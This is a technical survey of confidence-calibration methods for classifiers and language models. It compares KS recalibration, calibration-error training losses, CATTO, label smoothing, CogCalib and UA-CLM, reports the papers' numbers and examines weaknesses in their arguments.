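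In one artificial test, about 5% of the inputs followed a different pattern from the rest. A straight-line model trained on squared error did not fit this group, and its 90% ranges contained far fewer than 90% of the group's true values. With the KS penalty, the ranges contained close to 90% of the group's values too, but the model's squared error was higher. The experiment shows that a model can be trained on a smoothed KS distance. However, that distance compares two distributions of errors and does not measure whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

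Survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death, has its own KS method. If a model's predictions are right, 10% of patients should die by the time the model gave them a 10% chance of having died, and likewise for every other percentage. The KS measure in *KSP* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest departure from this rule. Some patients leave the study alive. If the model gave such a patient a 40% chance of having died by then, the measure spreads that patient evenly over the predicted probabilities from 40% to 100%.

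KSP adjusts an already trained model to reduce the KS measure directly, without a smoothed substitute, and preserves a standard score for how well the model ranks patients. Park and colleagues say the method is sensitive to models that divide time into steps and less robust when many events have the same recorded time. They also discuss using the KS measure during training rather than afterwards.

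### The closest uses on language models

No published study appears to have used KS recalibration on a language model or trained one with a KS loss. Researchers also rarely use the KS error to evaluate language models' confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a binned error with 20 equal bins as typical. Smoothed ECE also avoids bins, by giving answers gradually less weight the further apart they are in confidence. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports it alongside ordinary ECE.

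*Zero-shot Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Large Language Models* (2024) computes a KS statistic for a system that uses a language model to predict how a simulated environment will change. The statistic tests whether the true values fall evenly across the predicted distributions, much as KSP does for survival times. The test applies to numerical forecasts rather than answers that can be marked right or wrong, and it does not correct them.

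Other fitted curves have worked well on language models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) used answers to MMLU questions to train an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether other models' answers were right. On trivia questions from a different dataset, the model still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its ECE was 0.105. Fitting a spline on 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 answers, reduced ECE to 0.031 and left AUROC unchanged. The spline method, from Lucena (2018), does not use KS running totals, but it also produces a smooth curve from raw to corrected confidence.

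*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) shows that temperature scaling can leave a model poorly calibrated because it adjusts only a single number. It compares several corrections, each fitted on 1,000 labelled examples. When DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the emotional intensity of texts, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.534. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.313. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers and can shift confidence as well as stretch it, reduced it to 0.028. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps, reduced it to 0.033.

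The likely reason is that temperature scaling can lower a single confidence towards 50% but never below it. After temperature scaling, the Brier score was 0.251, almost exactly what a model would get by always stating 50%. The ECE implies that only about a fifth of the ratings were right, so the confidence needed to be much lower. A KS spline could also have lowered it that far, since its slope can take any value.

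Confidence scores can be better calibrated after recalibration and still not be useful. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), recalibration reduced the Brier score of CodeLlama's average token confidence from 0.856 to 0.061 on one set of programming tasks. Giving every program the same confidence, equal to the overall pass rate, would have produced a Brier score almost as low. The original confidence barely separated working programs from broken ones, and no recalibration curve could have fixed that.

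### Applying the method to answer letters and whole answers

Multiple-choice questions would be the simplest place to start. A developer would collect questions with known answers, record the probability the model assigns to its preferred letter on each, fit the spline, and test it on other questions.

KS recalibration uses an answer's position in the sorted list of confidences, so it depends almost entirely on their order. This would help with the small Qwen model that Sumit and colleagues studied, which was almost completely certain of nearly half its answers. These answers are hard to tell apart on a scale from 0 to 1, but they take up nearly half of the sorted list, so the spline could still detect differences in accuracy among them if the scores were left unrounded.

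Having too little data could be a problem. With 600 questions and 6 knots, there are about 100 answers per knot. If 70% of them are right, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. With the 5,000 held-out examples that Gupta and colleagues used for the smaller image datasets, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. Using fewer knots would help when there are few questions.

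For longer answers, the input could be the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or any other score that tends to be higher for right answers, even if it isn't a probability. The spline would correct one number per answer, so it wouldn't change confidence in a particular wording, as changing token probabilities does. But someone would have to mark every held-out answer as right or wrong, which is difficult for open-ended writing. The prompt would also have to stay the same, because Kim and Kang found that changing only the text before an answer can change both its token score and its rank.

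The method is less suited to scores with few distinct values. For example, agreement among five samples gives at most five levels of confidence, so a developer can measure accuracy at each level without a spline. The same applies to a model that mostly states its confidence as one of a few round numbers.

KS recalibration would not be hard to try, but it is unclear whether it would improve on existing corrections. Platt scaling and isotonic regression already fix large errors in language models' confidence that temperature scaling cannot. To justify its extra flexibility, a KS spline would have to beat them on new questions, including some unlike the held-out questions used to fit it.

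## Can calibration error itself be put in the loss?

Training can minimize calibration error directly, whereas focal loss changes confidence only indirectly and Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) recalibration is applied after training. This can work, but only if another part of the loss rewards right answers, and the results depend heavily on which error measure is used.

### Why minimizing ECE alone fails

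Training follows the slope of the loss, and *Meta-Calibration* (2021) points out two places where expected calibration error (ECE) has no useful slope. First, if one bin ends at 80%, an answer whose confidence falls from 80.1% to 79.9% moves into another bin and abruptly changes the averages in both. Second, accuracy stays constant until the model's preferred answer changes, and then jumps. The slope can therefore be used to fit confidence to accuracy, but not to get more answers right.

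Small batches also inflate ECE, because it counts the chance error in each bin as miscalibration. If a bin receives only three answers with 70% confidence, the measured accuracy will be off by 21 percentage points on average even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

Batch size seems to matter more than the hard edges of the bins. In *ESD*, Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) added plain ECE, which uses hard-edged bins, to the loss of an image classifier on CIFAR-100. The classifier's ECE was 22.4% with cross-entropy alone, 21.0% with the added term and batches of 128 images, and 14.6% with the added term and batches of 512. Large samples do not always help, though. *h-calibration* (2025) describes an attempt to fit a correction to two trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by minimizing ECE. For one classifier, ECE fell on the fitting data but not on the test data, and for the other it stayed high on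 both.

The most basic problem is that a model can reach zero ECE without being accurate. It only has to state its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which is 25% for a model that guesses among four options. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models on a calibration term alone. ECE fell to between 0.02% and 1.3%, but accuracy on four-option questions was only 23% to 28%.

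Researchers therefore usually combine two losses:

total loss = task loss + λ × calibration term

The task loss is usually cross-entropy, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer risks for better calibration. Like a KS loss, the calibration term needs examples the model has not learned. Karandikar and colleagues reserved part of the training set for this in 2021, and Yoon and colleagues reserved 10% of it.

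### Smoother measures of calibration error

The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain proposed in 2018, compares pairs of answers instead of using bins. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) gives this formula for its square:

MMCE² = E[(y − c)(y′ − c′) k(c, c′)]

Here c and c′ are the confidences in two randomly drawn answers, and y and y′ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The kernel k measures how close the two confidences are. *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning* (2023) gives the example e^(−|c − c′|/φ), which is 1 when the confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart. The developer has to choose the width φ.

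Suppose both answers have 80% confidence. The product is 0.04 if both are right, −0.16 if only one is, and 0.64 if both are wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time at this confidence, the product averages zero. If it is right only 60% of the time, the average is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap between confidence and accuracy. With a suitable kernel, MMCE is zero only for a calibrated model, as *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes.

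Karandikar and colleagues kept the bins but softened their edges. In soft-binned ECE, each answer belongs partly to every bin, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* gives its share in each as

u(c) = softmax(−(c − m)² / τ)

where m stands for the list of bin centers and τ controls the softness. With two bins centered on 75% and 85% and τ = 0.01, an answer with 79% confidence counts 55% towards the lower bin and 45% towards the upper one. At 81% the shares are reversed, so crossing 80% no longer causes a jump. The loss then combines the gaps between accuracy and confidence in the soft bins. In the version that *Uncertainty Aware Training to Improve Deep Learning Model Calibration* (2023) applies to heart scans, it is

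(Σ_b w_b |accuracy_b − confidence_b|^p)^(1/p)

where w_b is bin b's share of the answers. With p = 1, this is ordinary ECE with soft bins, while a larger p gives large gaps more weight.

Accuracy is still a step function in this loss. *Meta-Calibration* also softens accuracy, and according to the review, its measure follows ordinary ECE more closely and produces better-calibrated models. Soft bins are still used for recalibration, as in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), which fits temperatures using 15 of them. It smooths the corner of the absolute value because the standard version oscillated late in training.

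Expected Squared Difference (ESD), which Yoon and colleagues propose, needs neither bins nor a kernel. It starts from the running gap behind the KS error:

d(t) = E[(y − c) × 1(c ≤ t)]

ESD = E[d(c′)²]

The term 1(c ≤ t) is 1 if the confidence is at most t and 0 otherwise. ESD averages the squared gap over all answers instead of taking the largest gap, as the KS error does, so its gradient does not depend on only one position in the list. The five answers used earlier to illustrate the KS error have an average squared gap of 0.018. ESD is closer to a KS training loss than the regression penalty of Gao and colleagues is, because it compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy.

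The square of a noisy estimate is too large on average, by the variance of the noise. Yoon and colleagues subtract an estimate of that variance, so the result is correct on average even for small batches. When they trained BERT to judge how two sentences are logically related, ECE was 0.98% with batches of 512 and 1.06% with batches of 64.

They compared the three measures in 2023, tuning λ and the other settings for each. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over five training runs. SNLI and ANLI are sets of sentence pairs with three possible labels.

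| Model and data | Temperature scaling | Cross-entropy | With MMCE | With soft-binned ECE | With ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | before | 23.8 | 13.9 | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | after | 5.74 | 4.91 | 4.94 | 4.85 |
| BERT, SNLI | before | 4.20 | 1.11 | 1.82 | 0.98 |
| BERT, SNLI | after | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa, ANLI | before | 35.9 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 28.8 |
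| RoBERTa, ANLI | after | 4.16 | 3.71 | 3.98 | 3.49 |

ESD had the lowest ECE in every row, but its accuracy was about one percentage point lower. Temperature scaling reduced ECE far more on CIFAR-100 and ANLI than any of the added terms did, and afterwards the four losses were within about one point of each other. As with focal loss, much of the apparent gain was a general reduction in confidence that a single temperature parameter could have achieved. BERT and RoBERTa also only choose among three labels here, so these results are weak evidence about models that write text.

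### Preference collapse

For chat models, the main source of miscalibration is the training that follows pretraining. Xiao and colleagues trace part of it to what they call preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A model that matched them would give A 70% of the pair's combined probability, but preference tuning usually pushes the share higher:

π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)) > P(people prefer A to B)

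where π is the probability the model gives to a reply. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

The four models they studied were overconfident after preference tuning, with ECE between 14.2% and 20.1%. Preference collapse is a plausible explanation, but they did not vary the amount of collapse and observe its effect on the answer letters. Other effects of the same training could also have raised confidence.

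### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the finished chat model on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The plain version uses cross-entropy on the answer letter only. The regularized version also trains the model to predict the words of the question. This makes the model much more accurate but leaves it overconfident, so the regularized version also adds a calibration term.

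The calibration term avoids differentiating through bins by alternating between two steps:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, and compute the accuracy in each bin.
2. Train the model towards that accuracy, using the squared difference between its probabilities and the target.

If 70% of the answers in the top bin are right, the target for the preferred letter on each of those questions is 0.70, and the other letters share the remaining 0.30. The targets stay fixed while the weights change, and the bins are recomputed on the next pass.

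Xiao and colleagues trained on 3,000 questions from three datasets and tested on 2,000 others from the same datasets. The table gives the ECE of the chosen letter, in percent.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Plain fine-tuning | Regularized fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.53 | 11.26 | 2.39 | 8.97 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.22 | 5.98 | 3.79 | 4.74 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.55 | 6.65 | 5.44 | 9.89 |
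| Mistral-7B | 20.10 | 8.02 | 6.51 | 9.79 |

Their main result, a fall in ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, comes from the plain version, which has no calibration term. They found that adding one to this version made little difference. The improvement therefore came from ordinary cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, applied directly to the answer letter. Fine-tuning did little harm to the models' other abilities. When GPT-4 compared replies from before and after, it chose the fine-tuned model's between 46% and 62% of the time.

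Temperature scaling did better than plain fine-tuning for all four models on class-wise ECE, which covers the probability of every answer letter, not just the chosen one. Its errors were 3.4% to 4.9%, against 5.8% to 8.0% for plain fine-tuning.

The regularized version did better than temperature scaling for two of the four models and worse for the other two. Its accuracy gains were large, from 62% to 83% for Llama, but on a fourth dataset it had not trained on, Llama improved only from 78% to 80%. Much of what the model learned seems to have been specific to the training datasets.

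### What the calibration term contributed

Xiao and colleagues also varied λ in the regularized version, which shows the effect of the calibration term more directly. All figures are percentages.

| λ | Llama ECE | Llama accuracy | Vicuna ECE | Vicuna accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 89.6 | 12.2 | 83.2 |
| 0.4 | 15.4 | 84.1 | 16.2 | 73.2 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 83.4 | 4.7 | 60.2 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 | 38.8 |
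| Calibration term only | 0.02 | 24.8 | 1.3 | 22.9 |

At λ = 1, the recommended setting, Llama is no better calibrated than without the calibration term and is 6 points less accurate. Olmo and Mistral show the same pattern. Only Vicuna's ECE clearly improves, but its accuracy falls by 23 points. A small λ makes calibration worse for all four models, and a large one pushes them towards guessing.

Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off with an accuracy threshold. They define a target model as the most accurate model with zero ECE. Models less accurate than the target are in the "calibratable regime" and could in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while more accurate models are in the "non-calibratable regime" and must keep some calibration error. Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any accuracy a, there is a model with that accuracy whose probabilities differ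 from the target's by at most 2|a* − a| on average, where a* is the target's accuracy. If a* is 60%, for example, some model with 55% accuracy has probabilities within 0.10 of the target's on average.

The two regimes make more sense as a description of what fine-tuning tends to produce, because the threshold cannot be a hard limit on the ECE of chosen answers. Setting a model's confidence in every answer to its average accuracy gives zero ECE without changing its answers or accuracy, provided the model does better than chance. The most accurate model could therefore always meet the definition of the target. The location of the threshold for a given model is also unknown, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

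Their experiments cover only multiple-choice questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning improved the ranking of answers or mostly lowered confidence.

### CATTO: a calibration term inside preference tuning

Instead of repairing a model after preference tuning, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, try to prevent the damage. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ is

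−ln σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), with r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where σ is the sigmoid function, π_ref is the model before tuning and β is a constant. Halving the probability of both replies leaves this loss unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them. DPO therefore does not control the overall level of the probabilities.

CATTO adds a term for every token. Let c be the highest probability the model gives to any token at that position. The method estimates correctness from the lead of the correct token over its strongest rival:

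z = σ(p_correct − p_rival)

L_cal = average over tokens of [z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c]

If the correct token has a probability of 0.8 and its rival 0.1, z is 0.67 and the token's loss is 0.40. The lead ranges from −1 to 1, so z lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The total loss is the DPO loss plus the calibration terms for both replies, weighted by λ = 0.1, with 1 − z replacing z for the rejected reply.

They tested CATTO on Qwen3-4B, which wrote out its reasoning and then gave a label. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to that label. On RewardBench 2, the model picks the best of four replies, and on TL;DR, it predicts which of two summaries people preferred. The third column shows a variant that compares c with z by cross-entropy. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

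| Data | ECE, DPO | ECE, cross-entropy variant | ECE, CATTO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 19.41 | 15.78 | 15.10 | 65.44 | 64.11 |
| SNLI | 26.74 | 20.26 | 19.13 | 75.36 | 78.52 |
| ANLI | 24.72 | 24.19 | 22.50 | 72.04 | 72.45 |
| TL;DR | 28.51 | 26.66 | 25.97 | 63.87 | 64.26 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.86 | 23.85 | 23.31 | 73.40 | 73.09 |

CATTO lowered ECE on all five datasets, by 2.2 to 7.6 points, without much effect on accuracy. It also did better than regularized calibration-aware fine-tuning, which lowered DPO's ECE by only 0.9 to 4.1 points in these tests and took 10 to 30 times as long to train. But the remaining ECE of 15% to 26% is still poor.

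Shorter training may explain part of the gain. Parikh and colleagues trained the CATTO models for two passes on 500 preference pairs, and the DPO models for six passes. The cross-entropy variant also used 500 pairs, and its ECE was within 1.7 points of CATTO's everywhere. In the self-training experiments of Sumit and colleagues, training less also improved calibration. Comparing CATTO with a DPO model given the same shortened training would have shown how much the calibration term contributed.

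The comparison with temperature scaling is also weak. Parikh and colleagues applied it only to the model before DPO, and the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 62.9% to 60.2%. Ordinary temperature scaling cannot change the chosen answer, but they used the fitted temperature to sample text, which changes the reasoning and the answer as well as the confidence. It is still unknown whether ordinary temperature scaling fitted after DPO would match CATTO.

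One result does suggest that CATTO's confidence ranks answers better than DPO's. When each model generated eight answers and the most confident one was kept, accuracy on SNLI was 82.8% with CATTO and 68.5% with DPO. On RewardBench 2, the figures were 72.2% and 65.4%.

Models trained on MMLU with CATTO had an ECE 1.5 to 10.4 points lower on the other datasets than models trained with DPO. These results are hard to interpret because the models' accuracy was so low. CATTO's accuracy was 16.8% on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%, and 29.6% on TL;DR, where guessing would give 50%.

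### Why the absolute gap favors certainty

CATTO's calibration term has a mathematical weakness that it shares with AlignCal, a loss for models that answer questions about images. Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Refine and Align*, define AlignCal as

L = p_y(1 − p_max) + (1 − p_y)p_max

where p_y is the probability of the correct answer and p_max is the probability of the model's preferred answer. Both losses are smooth versions of the absolute gap |y − c| between outcome and confidence.

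The absolute gap is the same as the plain distance in the earlier comparison of scoring rules, and it favors certainty. If a model is right 70% of the time, the expected absolute gap at confidence c is 0.7 − 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 1, while the expected squared gap is lowest at c = 0.7.

AlignCal replaces the outcome with p_y, so it could in principle behave differently. With two options, let p be the probability of the preferred one. When the model is right, p_y is p and the loss is 2p(1 − p). When it is wrong, p_y is 1 − p and the loss is 1 − 2p(1 − p). Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives

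0.3 + 0.8p(1 − p)

which is also lowest at p = 1. The same calculation for CATTO's term, as applied to preferred replies, has the same result:

| Confidence | Absolute gap | AlignCal | CATTO, preferred reply | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Minimizing the average absolute gap between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) can make a model more overconfident, as Pandey and colleagues' own illustration shows. A tumor classifier assigns 90% confidence to each of its predictions for five patients, and three are correct. The average gap is 0.42. It would rise to 0.48 at the calibrated confidence of 60% and fall to 0.40 at 100%.

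Both papers justify their losses by proving that the expected absolute gap is never smaller than the ECE. But minimizing an upper bound helps only if the bound is low where the ECE is low. In the 70% example, the bound is 0.42 at the calibrated confidence, where the ECE is zero, and 0.30 at full confidence, where the ECE is also 0.30. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute gap pushes confidence to 0 or 1 when the outcome is either right or wrong. They argue that replacing the outcome with z solves this, and state that the loss is lowest when c = z. But they show that, for a fixed z, the loss is linear in c, so its minimum is at c = 0 or c = 1.

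These losses can still improve calibration in practice because neither is used alone. In CATTO, the term for rejected replies has the opposite effect, lowering the model's confidence in their tokens. CATTO may therefore work partly as a second preference loss, which would also be consistent with it choosing better among eight answers.

Pandey and colleagues add AlignCal to focal loss. They describe focal loss as strictly proper, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues had already proved that it is not. Focal loss lowers confidence and AlignCal raises it, so the two biases can cancel, but the λ that balances them depends on the question. With two options and γ = 2, the combined loss is lowest at the true probability when λ is about 2.4 for questions the model gets right 70% of the time, and about 1.4 for those it gets right 80% of the time.

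Their results are correspondingly mixed. For Gemma 3 4B, a model that handles images and text, adding AlignCal to focal loss cut ECE from 23.2% to 5.8% on school science questions, but only from 17.8% to 13.7% on yes-or-no questions about medical scans. In a system they built where several such models debate their answers, AlignCal lowered ECE from 18.0% to 5.5% on the science questions but raised it from 7.3% to 9.8% on the medical ones. Dirichlet calibration, a recalibration method that adjusts the probabilities of all the options together, reached 4.1% on the medical questions without retraining any of the models.

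## Can a loss use the model's own uncertainty, token by token?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is measured over a group of answers, so it is awkward to use as a training loss. Other losses work on one token or one training example at a time. The simplest, label smoothing, softens every target by the same amount. More recent methods adjust the loss according to how certain the model currently is and whether it is right.

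### Label smoothing

In ordinary cross-entropy, the target puts all the probability on the recorded token. Label smoothing takes away a share β and divides it evenly among all K possible tokens:

target_k = (1 − β) y_k + β/K

Here y_k is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for the others. With four answer letters and β = 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the right letter and 2.5% for each of the others. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the recorded token gets 90% and every other token gets almost nothing.

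With the smoothed four-letter target, the loss is lowest when the right answer leads by 3.6 points and rises beyond that, so training doesn't push confidence up without limit as cross-entropy does. But smoothing also biases the model towards underconfidence, much as focal loss does. If a token follows a certain text 70% of the time, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of about 63%. This bias can help when fine-tuning would otherwise make the model overconfident.

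In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) compared open models before and after instruction tuning. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the tuned models were visibly more overconfident, whichever dataset their developers had used. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets. The table gives the ECE on MMLU without smoothing and with smoothing at β = 0.1.

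| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. But Huang and colleagues did not compare it with temperature scaling, which might have done as well. Gemma's accuracy was only about 53%, so an ECE of 0.34 suggests that it was overconfident almost everywhere. A single temperature can remove much of that kind of error.

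Their explanation of the damage is partly speculative. They borrow a theoretical bound that links good calibration on new data to varied internal features, and suggest that fine-tuning reduces this variety while smoothing preserves it, but they did not measure this in their own models. They also prove that the smoothing term closely tracks the average gap between the highest output score and the others, which gives a simpler reason for the improvement.

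Smoothing also creates a memory problem. A batch of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000 produce about two billion output scores. Existing memory-saving code avoids storing them all, because ordinary cross-entropy needs only the recorded token's score and a running total for the softmax. Smoothing also needs the sum of all the scores, so Huang and colleagues wrote code that processes the scores in blocks and adds up this sum along the way. For Gemma 2 2B, their code used 1,164 MB and took 73 milliseconds to compute the loss and its gradients. The standard code used 28,000 MB and took 105 milliseconds, while a compiled version used 16,000 MB and took 62 milliseconds.

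### When label smoothing stops helping

Smoothing clearly improved the calibration of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but helped the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions much less. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden size D, the number of values the model uses to represent each position in the text. The model computes its output scores from these values. If the values and the final layer's weights stay within fixed limits, the largest possible gap between scores grows with √D.

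Call this limit R, the greatest possible length of the vector of scores. The highest probability the model can give any token is then about

e^R / (e^R + V − 1)

where V is the vocabulary size. With R = 12, the highest possible probability is 84% for a vocabulary of 32,000 but only 39% for one of 256,000. A hidden size about 1.6 times as large would raise R to 15, and the 39% to 93%. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very confident, in which case smoothing has no overconfidence to correct and can make underconfidence worse.

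The results for Gemma 2 2B fit this theory badly. The model has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, but it was the most overconfident of the three models in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues point out that Gemma 2 caps its output scores, and argue that this allows small models to become overconfident. But a cap limits how far apart the scores can be, so by itself it should make high confidence harder to reach. The theory sets an upper limit on confidence, and real models may stay well below it.

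### CogCalib: softening only what the model already knows

The training data also affects calibration. Without smoothing, Llama 3 8B's ECE was three times as high after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the overconfidence to examples the model could already answer before fine-tuning.

They asked a model each question with ten different prompts. They classed an example as known if the model's preferred reply was right every time, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even when they sampled repeatedly. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six equally large sets of multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, ranging from all unknown to all known. Calibration got worse as the share of known examples rose, and even a fifth harmed it.

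On the known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. On the unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. At step 600, the model's confidence also separated right from wrong answers better after training on unknown questions (AUROC 0.85) than after training on known ones (0.77). Image classifiers become overconfident in much the same way, but a pretrained language model can already answer many of the questions when fine-tuning begins.

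Removing the known examples is not a reliable solution. Deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Filling the training set with unfamiliar facts has its own risk, because earlier research found that this can trigger hallucinations. Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, keeps all the examples and changes the loss:

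loss = cross-entropy + I × α × calibration term

I is 1 when the cross-entropy of the correct answer is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. A value below the threshold is taken as a sign that the model knows the answer. α sets the strength. The calibration term can be label smoothing, a variant of it that penalizes only score gaps beyond a chosen margin, or a bonus for high entropy.

The threshold has to change because the model learns new answers during training. At regular intervals, CogCalib tests the model on a separate set of questions and picks the threshold that best separates those it answers correctly from those it answers incorrectly. "Known" therefore means "currently answered correctly". Training also begins with a short phase in which the model adapts to the answer format, since an unusual format could make a familiar fact look unfamiliar.

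The table shows the ECE, in percent, of Llama 3 8B with label smoothing as the calibration term. The test questions are the same kind as the training questions.

| Data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With temperature scaling | CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| Winogrande, small | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Winogrande, medium | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 |
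| BoolQ | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2.1 points. For this model, Wang and colleagues report that CogCalib reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement carried over to other subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, the entropy version had an ECE of 9.5% on MMLU psychology questions, compared with 23.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

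The advantage over temperature scaling is less convincing, because temperature scaling did unusually badly. It normally works well when the test questions resemble those used to fit the temperature. On BoolQ, where each question has only two options, the model's confidence was nearly 10 points too high on average. A well-fitted temperature should remove most of that error, but the one used here removed less than 2 points.

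The entropy version is also sensitive to its settings. On ARC-Challenge, its ECE was 7.2% with the weight Wang and colleagues chose, 0.1, but above 15% with weights of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.125, which is worse than temperature scaling. The two versions based on label smoothing were more stable.

Treating known and unknown examples differently has better support. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied the calibration term to every example, or to the same number of randomly chosen examples. In a separate test on medical questions, softening the unknown examples consistently lowered accuracy on other tasks, while softening the known ones made little difference.

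### UA-CLM: raising entropy where the model is wrong

CogCalib keeps ordinary cross-entropy for answers the model gets wrong. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo, 2024) proposes uncertainty-aware causal language modeling (UA-CLM), a loss that also makes the model less certain about its mistakes.

At each position in the training text, the method checks whether the model's most likely token matches the recorded one. Let p be the probability of that most likely token and H the entropy of the model's whole distribution. The loss for the position is

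−p ln(tanh H) if the token is wrong

−(1 − p) ln(1 − tanh H) if it is right

Tanh converts entropy to a scale that starts at 0 for complete certainty and approaches 1 as uncertainty grows. A wrong token adds more to the first term when its probability is high and the distribution has low entropy. A correct token adds more to the second term when its probability is low and the entropy is high. The total loss is the average over the wrong tokens plus the average over the correct ones.

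With only two possible tokens, the values are as follows:

| p | tanh H | Loss if wrong | Loss if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

Krishnan and colleagues tracked entropy during fine-tuning. With UA-CLM, entropy fell on right tokens and rose on wrong ones, as intended, whereas the cross-entropy loss lowered it on both.

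The term for wrong tokens does not include the probability of the recorded token, so lowering the term spreads out the model's probability without indicating which token should receive it. The model can still learn indirectly, because if the flattening happens to bring the recorded token to the top, the other term then makes the model more certain of it.

This would be a serious problem in pretraining, because an untrained model gets nearly every token wrong. Krishnan and colleagues used UA-CLM only for fine-tuning, and the label smoothing and CogCalib experiments also covered only fine-tuning. Another reason for caution is Nakkiran and colleagues' theory that base models are well calibrated because of cross-entropy.

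### Separating errors is not the same as calibrating

Suppose a model's preferred token is right 70% of the time in some kind of context. A calibrated model gives it a probability of 70% every time. UA-CLM's ideal model is instead certain whenever it is right and highly uncertain whenever it is wrong. No model can achieve this if it can't tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong.

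The probability p that gives the lowest expected loss in that situation depends on the other tokens in the batch, because UA-CLM averages the right and wrong tokens separately. If 90% of the tokens in a batch are right, each wrong token counts nine times as much as each right one. The table gives this value of p when there are two possible tokens.

| How often the token is right | Best p if 70% of the batch is right | Best p if 90% of the batch is right |
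|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 50% |
| 90% | 84% | 68% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

A proper scoring rule would give 70%, 90% and 99% in both columns. UA-CLM ranks the tokens correctly, but its probabilities are too low and change with the accuracy of the rest of the batch. If all the tokens were equally reliable, the best p would be 68% whether they were right 60% or 95% of the time.

The best defence of UA-CLM is that poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. For example, a correction after training can raise confidences of 50%, 68% and 90% to 70%, 90% and 99%. In terms of the Brier score, UA-CLM is meant to increase resolution, and the calibration term can be reduced afterwards. As with label smoothing, its bias towards low confidence may also offset some of the overconfidence that fine-tuning causes.

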